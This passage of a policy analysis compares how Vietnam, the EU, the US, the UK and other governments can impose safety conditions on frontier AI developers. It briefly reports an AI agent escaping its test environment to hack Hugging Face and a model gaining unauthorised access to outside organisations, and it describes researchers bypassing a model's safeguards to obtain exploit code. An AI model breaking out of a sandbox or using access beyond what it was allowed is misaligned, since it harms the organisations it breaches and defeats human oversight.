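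Leicht also argues that a government that uses its influence on a global safety goal has less left for its own needs, and that safety advocates who ask for this lose credibility at home. He would rather they help governments defend hospitals and power grids against misuse, prepare for job losses and plan for a world with more powerful AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

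Vietnam has particular reason to worry about retaliation. The United States buys about 30% of its exports and imposed a 20% tariff on most Vietnamese goods in 2025. Before suspending a leading American model, a ministry would have to consider the possible harm to furniture and electronics factories that depend on sales to the United States.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the jurisdictions they studied have already done what Leicht recommends. Those jurisdictions' rules mainly cover public purchasing, banks, online platforms and other places where people use AI. Schwab and colleagues think this design is deliberate and may serve different purposes, and they warn against treating it as a failed attempt to regulate models.

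They still think rules on use leave a gap. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends largely on its training data and safety training, which a school or bank using the model does not control. Officials can also test for a dangerous ability before release, whereas a ban on a use can be enforced only after someone breaks it. They argue that countries could start by giving existing evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings, without waiting for an international agreement.

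The study cannot settle whether Leicht is right about enforcement, because the researchers compared legal texts and did not observe whether developers changed their models. They also cite an argument that companies can keep the same model in every market and change only the paperwork, such as risk assessments and disclosures. If so, Leicht overstates how much foreign rules interfere with development, but the rules would also improve safety less than their drafters hope.

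Leicht's position allows that these countries could influence how models are developed, but only if they first become strong enough to matter. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that countries without frontier models face most of the risks and get few of the benefits. He has proposed that allied democracies build such models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to his interviewer, Reed. Those democracies would then have jurisdiction over the developers, but Vietnam, as a one-party state, would be outside the group he has in mind.

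### Market access and its price

A government can always threaten to keep a company out of its market, and Vietnam has done so successfully. In April 2020, Reuters reported that state-owned telecommunications companies had taken Facebook's servers in Vietnam offline for about seven weeks, which made the site very slow. Facebook then agreed to remove more posts that the government considered illegal.

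Facebook earned a lot of money in Vietnam and could satisfy the government by hiding posts from users there. The leadership also had a strong interest in suppressing the criticism of the state at issue in the case. Like Singapore, Vietnam would find it much harder to change how a foreign developer trains its models.

Several countries together could demand more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer makes a yearly profit of $100 million in each of eight countries, and that a safety measure would cost it $500 million a year. If only one country insists on the measure, the developer leaves that country. If all eight insist, it complies because leaving would lose it $800 million a year. If three of the eight drop out, the profit at stake falls to $500 million, the same as the cost of the measure, and the developer no longer gains by complying.

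Each government would be tempted to leave the dispute with Washington to the others. Leicht sees the same weakness in a more drastic proposal for a coalition to threaten the United States with sabotage of digital infrastructure. He calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and notes that any member would gain a lot by defecting. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) is more hopeful about ordinary cooperation. It describes a loose network that already shares information about AI risks and includes the EU, the UK, Japan and Kenya, though the network was not designed for political action.

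### Contracts, representatives and permits

As a customer, a government can set conditions without banning anything. In June 2026 the science ministry issued criteria for choosing and testing AI platforms for civil servants nationwide, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Chính thức có bộ tiêu chí đánh giá nền tảng AI* (2026). The ministry could ask every bidder for the results of independent safety tests and repeat some of them itself. Japan's purchasing guideline partly follows this approach by requiring suppliers of generative AI to pass a check before use and another after a major update.

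A safety condition on government contracts works best if it concerns evidence and applies equally to all bidders. Vietnam's law gives AI products preference in public bidding, and officials could use that to favour domestic companies. If a Vietnamese model won a contract despite weaker test results than a foreign model, foreign developers would conclude that nationality mattered more than safety. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that middle powers use binding and reciprocal procurement, which would make their contracts more valuable to suppliers. But a developer that does not want government contracts can ignore these terms.

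A local representative gives officials someone to question and serve with orders. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam, and those whose systems require outside certification need a commercial presence or an authorised representative. Tilleke & Gibbins note that Decree 142 does not clarify how these requirements apply to services sold across borders. Even if the rule were clear, a representative with a small office and no engineers could only pass on a demand for test results to the provider.

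Vietnam can use data centre permits to control only the computers on its own soil. The law also gives it a stronger power by requiring important AI applications in essential sectors, on a list set by the prime minister, to run on national AI infrastructure. The operators of that infrastructure could refuse to host a model until they had seen its test results. An American developer that lets nobody else hold its weights would then have to install them in a data centre it trusted or give up these customers. Hospitals might lose access to the best model, so officials would have to decide whether the added control justified that risk.

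### When nobody needs to sell the model

Open-weight models weaken all of these levers. A Vietnamese company can download a Chinese or American model, adapt it and offer it under its own name, which makes the company the provider. The original developer may have no office, customers or income in Vietnam, so barring it from the market would cost it almost nothing. The Chinese or US government could restrict the next release, but the Vietnamese government has no say in that.

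Vietnam is unlikely to discourage such downloads because of its industrial goals. Its AI law promotes open-source code as a way to strengthen technological autonomy. An open model can run on national infrastructure without a foreign company's consent, and its users are protected if a foreign supplier raises prices or cuts them off. The government gains this independence because no developer controls its access to the model, but that also leaves it with no developer to hold responsible.

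Officials can still supervise those who run the model inside the country. The largest open models need expensive servers, so relatively few data centres, cloud companies and ministries are likely to host them. A rule could require these operators to test a model before offering it to the public, keep logs and cut off customers who use it for attacks. Smaller models are harder to police because they run on ordinary computers.

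None of this would stop a criminal group in another country from using the same weights against a Vietnamese hospital. Leicht's advice is the most practical for that danger, because the government can pay for backups, software fixes and security staff without any developer's cooperation.

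## Regulatory models in the EU, the United States and the UK

Vietnam has little leverage over the foreign developers whose models its people use. Western governments have more, because most frontier developers are based in the United States, few would want to give up the EU's market, and several let a British institute test their models before release. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (Kulothungan and Gupta, 2025) makes the usual comparison with Asia and describes American policy as market-driven, European policy as precautionary and Asian policy as state-guided. Events in 2026 fit this division poorly.

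### Majone's case for independent agencies

The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone developed the theory of the regulatory state in the 1990s, when European governments were handing powers to independent agencies. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe* (1994) and later work, he pointed to the EU's small budget, about 1% of its members' combined income. The EU could not steer industry with subsidies, as Park's government did in South Korea, but it could write rules, because companies pay most of the cost of complying with them.

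Majone also offered an answer to the commitment problem. A government facing an election has reason to go easy on a large employer, and a new majority can repeal what the old one promised. His *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) distinguishes two reasons for delegating power. A minister who lacks time or expertise appoints an agent and overrules it when they disagree, but one who wants outsiders to believe a promise needs a trustee with different goals whom the minister cannot overrule. Central banks are the standard example of a trustee. An AI agency built this way would have one task, its own income and a head with a fixed term, so a prime minister could not order it to exempt a national champion.

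Such an agency is slower than a developmental ministry because its unelected officials justify their power through procedure. They consult before writing a rule, give reasons for their decisions and defend them in court. They may also know less about the industry, because the distance that protects them from capture keeps them out of the daily conversations in which MITI's officials learned what companies were doing. Majone expected specialised agencies to develop their own expertise, but that is easier with aircraft or medicines, which outsiders can study, than with an unreleased AI model.

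He reserved delegation for decisions that benefit society as a whole and left elected politicians to make those that mainly take from one group to give to another. Delaying an AI model could be either kind of decision. Preventing a cyberattack helps nearly everyone, but a long delay also shifts income and power from one company or country to another. Politicians are most likely to intervene in the decisions where a trustee would be most useful.

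### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

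The EU's law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. By the earlier estimate, a Korean team could pass that level in six months using only the state's chips. If the team offered the model in Europe, it could face duties that it would not have in South Korea.

Developers do not need permission to release a model in the EU, so it is up to the AI Office to intervene. The Office has sole authority over these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Office's powers since 2 August 2026: it can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines linked to turnover.

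The AI Office is less independent than Majone's trustee because it is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission also promotes European AI, so it combines promotion and regulation much as South Korea's science ministry does. In *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (2000), Majone warned that the Commission was becoming too political to make credible regulatory promises, and recommended independent European agencies.

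### The AI Office's first four months

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

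The first dispute concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Officials found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission's questions cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

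Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that an agent inside another company's systems is being tested in such conditions. If the companies win the argument, the EU's strictest rules will not cover some of the most serious accidents yet recorded with AI agents.

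In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had announced no such order and no fine. It had said before August that informal compliance talks would remain its "first tool of choice". An agency that wants developers' cooperation has good reason to start with talks, but other developers cannot see how the talks end.

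Staffing limits how many cases the EU AI Office can handle. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisors by 2030. The European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that in late November the office was still looking for experts to advise it on evaluating the most advanced models.

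The procedure will also take time. A regulation in force since 10 August lets developers see the case file and respond in writing to preliminary findings before the Commission fines them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These rights protect companies from arbitrary punishment, but they could also give a frontier developer time to release several more models before a case ends.

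### What the 2026 postponement says about credibility

On 8 July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act, less than a month before its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply. The amendment moved those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

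The delay had a practical justification, since the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It still resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, because companies that prepared on time spent money early, while those that waited lost nothing.

The EU limited the damage from the change by amending the law openly, giving every company the same extension and setting new dates. The amendment also tightened the law in one respect by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

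The delay does show a limit of delegation. An independent agency can protect enforcement from a minister, but legislators can still change the rules it enforces. Who bears the cost of compliance may also matter. The postponed duties fall on thousands of European banks, hospitals and manufacturers, while the duties that survived fall mostly on American developers. Europe has therefore kept strict rules where its own industry bears less of the cost. An order against France's Mistral, or one that led Washington to put tariffs on European cars, would be a harder test of its willingness to enforce them.

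### State laws and federal bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The main binding rules are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
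| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Yearly revenue for the fullest duties | No minimum | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Safety testing | The developer must evaluate the model | The developer must publish its approach and follow it | The developer must publish its approach and follow it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
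| Registration | The developer notifies the Commission | None | The developer files a statement with a new state office |

The two states mainly require developers to write plans for handling catastrophic risks and to follow them. California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither state sets a pass mark for tests. Because the states can fine developers for breaking their own published plans, a cautious company with a detailed plan has more ways to break the law than a careless one with a vague plan.

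Legislators in California and New York had first approved a stronger measure, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's governor vetoed the bill containing it in 2024, and New York's governor negotiated the ban out of the RAISE Act. The laws the two states eventually enacted came out of public legislative processes, but the industry's objections determined how strict they were.

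California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if someone is killed or injured. An agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test, as happened in the summer of 2026, may not count if nobody is hurt. But SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, and EU rules may turn out not to cover internal use.

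The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI rules in court. He also told the commerce department to use conditional support against safety conditions, by withholding some broadband money from states whose rules it considers too burdensome.

Some members of Congress want federal rules instead. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the commerce department. Under the bill, companies could owe up to $250,000 per violation per day. It had not become law by early December.

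### The export control of June 2026

The US government took two leading AI models off the market within days of their release, although it had no law designed for that purpose. Anthropic released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

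Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices, could use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

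The US government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws.

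Officials lifted the order in stages. On 26 June they let listed partners use Mythos 5 again, and *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes their finding of "significant progress". They removed the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

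This is the clearest case of a government accepting a loss to one of its own frontier developers over a danger in a model. No European procedure could have worked in an afternoon. Other developers noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

The order was nevertheless a poor safety condition, because no developer could have known in advance how to meet it. Anthropic says that American officials, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. That cooperation did not prevent the order. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government never published its letter or its reasons. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about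 foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence rule covering every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger because they distinguish between foreigners and Americans. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5. Government guidance from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the government authority to control remote access.

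Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that nobody knew why the government had singled out Anthropic, which the defence department had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Koreans had similar doubts about why the Kukje group was broken up. In the Anthropic case, a supposedly market-driven US government used a discretionary licence, private talks and the threat of renewed sanctions, all familiar from Park's South Korea.

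### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK has no general AI law. It asks existing regulators, such as the data protection and financial authorities, to apply five common principles in their own fields. For frontier models it relies on the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025.

The institute's specialists look for dangerous abilities and try to defeat models' safeguards. Their work gives British officials more of the knowledge that premise 1 requires than most regulators have, but no power to hold back a release. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, but the UK still relied on its existing regulators in mid-August 2026.

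Voluntary access to models can fail. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release, months after they had agreed to such tests at a summit hosted by Britain. Access later improved. Developers may also be franker with testers who cannot punish them, so the institute could learn less if it had the power to block releases. The government could preserve that frankness by leaving the testing to the institute and giving another body the power to act on its findings, though developers would soon see that what they told the institute could lead the other body to act against them.

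The events of June 2026 show that testing alone gives a government little control. The institute had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. When the US government issued its order, British users lost access to the model along with everyone else, and the UK government had no formal say. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for building their own AI.

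### The hidden developmental state

The contrast with Asia is also weaker when it comes to promoting industry. In *Swimming Against the Current* (2008), the American sociologist Fred Block argued that the United States had long had a developmental state, hidden by a public belief in free markets. It was a scattered network of small offices in agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, rather than one powerful ministry like Japan's. Officials in these offices picked technical problems, funded competing teams, introduced researchers to companies and investors, and dropped projects that failed. Their work contributed much to early computer science and the internet.

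Block and Matthew Keller tested the idea using a magazine's yearly awards for the hundred best innovations. In *Where Do Innovations Come From?* (2008), they found that 77 of the 88 American organisations that won in 2006 had received federal funding. This shows how widely public money was spread, but not that the innovations depended on it, since many capable laboratories would have received grants anyway.

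Block thought that secrecy weakened the system. Voters who do not know that the state helped create an industry have no reason to demand anything in return, and politicians can cut programmes that nobody defends. For the same reason, officials would struggle to ask AI developers for safety tests in exchange for help that the government barely acknowledges.

Governments now give that help much more openly. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories, and in 2025 the US government turned grants to Intel into a stake of almost 10% in the company. In a July 2025 order, it promised large data centres faster permits, federal land and financial support. Through its InvestAI programme, the EU aims to raise €200 billion (about $230 billion) of public and private money, partly for computing centres big enough to train frontier models. Britain offers data centres faster planning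 and grid connections in "AI growth zones".

American officials attach conditions to such support. Companies that take CHIPS Act money have to limit their expansion in China for ten years, and those that wanted more than $150 million had to plan childcare for their workers. None of the American, European or British programmes described here makes support depend on a frontier model passing a safety test, although the EU's computing programme is meant to serve "trustworthy" AI.

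The United States came close to imposing such a condition. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres to companies that agreed, among other things, to help the government evaluate the models there for national security risks. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any centre had opened under it. A president who wants faster construction can revoke a condition that a predecessor set by order, and Majone's trustee is supposed to prevent this kind of reversal.

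### An attempt to score national rules

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose a method for comparing governments that use such different tools. An evaluator collects all of a government's official laws, strategies, guidance and budgets up to a fixed date, then scores them against 25 criteria in five categories:

- **Risk and safety** (5 criteria), such as outside testing and the power to pause a system.
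- **Feasibility** (6), such as enforceability and the capacity of institutions.
- **Scope** (5), such as coverage from design to retirement.
- **Rights** (4), such as privacy and accountability.
- **Economic and social effects** (5), such as innovation and public trust.

Each criterion has several parts. A part scores 1 if the evaluator searched and found no provision, and 5 if the provision is detailed and complete. If the evaluator cannot tell, the part gets no score. The total is

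*S* = Σ (category weight × criterion weight × part weight × score),

with each category worth 20% by default and equal weights within it.

These weights matter for safety conditions because they give enforceability little influence on the total score. It is one of six criteria in a category worth 20%, so it counts for about 3.3% of the total. Raising a country from the lowest to the highest score on enforceability would add about 0.13 points (4 × 0.033) on a five-point scale. A government with unenforceable rules could easily make up the lost points with generous innovation programmes, which is why Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to look at the categories before the total.

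The scoring framework has not yet been applied in full to any country. In its one worked example, on legal force, the EU's and South Korea's AI laws would each get 5 and Singapore's main AI framework would get 2. The scores reflect what rules provide on paper, not how well officials enforce them, so South Korea's law would get 5 even though the country was deferring fines under it. The method also favours written duties over informal pressure, so it could underrate the guidance that Singapore's banks follow to stay on good terms with their supervisor. By default it excludes state and provincial law, so an assessment of the United States would leave out both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

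### Eight sets of rules on the four tests

The table below covers enforcement as well as law. It deals with frontier models where there is evidence about them, and otherwise with the closest case.

| Government | Detecting a breach | Imposing a costly sanction | Accepting the cost to growth | Letting outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Can demand documents and test models, but has few evaluators | Large fines and withdrawal from the market | Untested on frontier models | Announces some inquiries but keeps much of the evidence confidential |
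| United States (federal) | Voluntary testing and tips | Export licences | Halted two leading models for 18 days | Did not publish its order or reasons |
| California and New York | Published plans and incident reports | Fines that are small for large developers | Untested | Developers must publish their plans |
| United Kingdom | Skilled testers, with developers' consent | None for a release | No power to test its resolve | The institute publishes some findings |
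| South Korea | Developers' reports, with a testing system still in preparation | Can withdraw chips | Dropped a leading developer, but not over safety | Announces decisions without full scores |
| China | Strong on content, with little public evidence on other dangers | Can suspend a service | Punished large platforms, but not over frontier AI | Lists approved services but not refusals |
| Singapore | Strong for banks and data centres, weak for AI models | Strong only for companies with licences | Paused data centres and restricted its largest bank | Publishes formal actions but not private requests |
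| Vietnam | Incident reports, with few proven inspectors | Can suspend a system, though fines are tiny | Untested on AI | The law requires officials to publish findings |

No government in the table passes all four tests for frontier models, and the differences between governments do not match the division between developmental and regulatory states. The US and Chinese governments have gone furthest in hurting their own leading technology companies, but both used broad discretion that left companies unable to predict how the next case would be handled. The EU and California give companies clearer rules and more protection against arbitrary treatment, but have yet to show that they will enforce those rules when doing so would hurt their own interests.

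Different bodies also hold the technical knowledge and the legal power. Britain's testers may understand a new model better than any other officials outside the United States, but they cannot delay its release. The AI Office can order a model off the European market, but has only a few dozen people to judge whether it should. The two could help each other without a new law if developers agreed to let the British institute share its results with the AI Office, though a developer that expected a bad result would have good reason to refuse.
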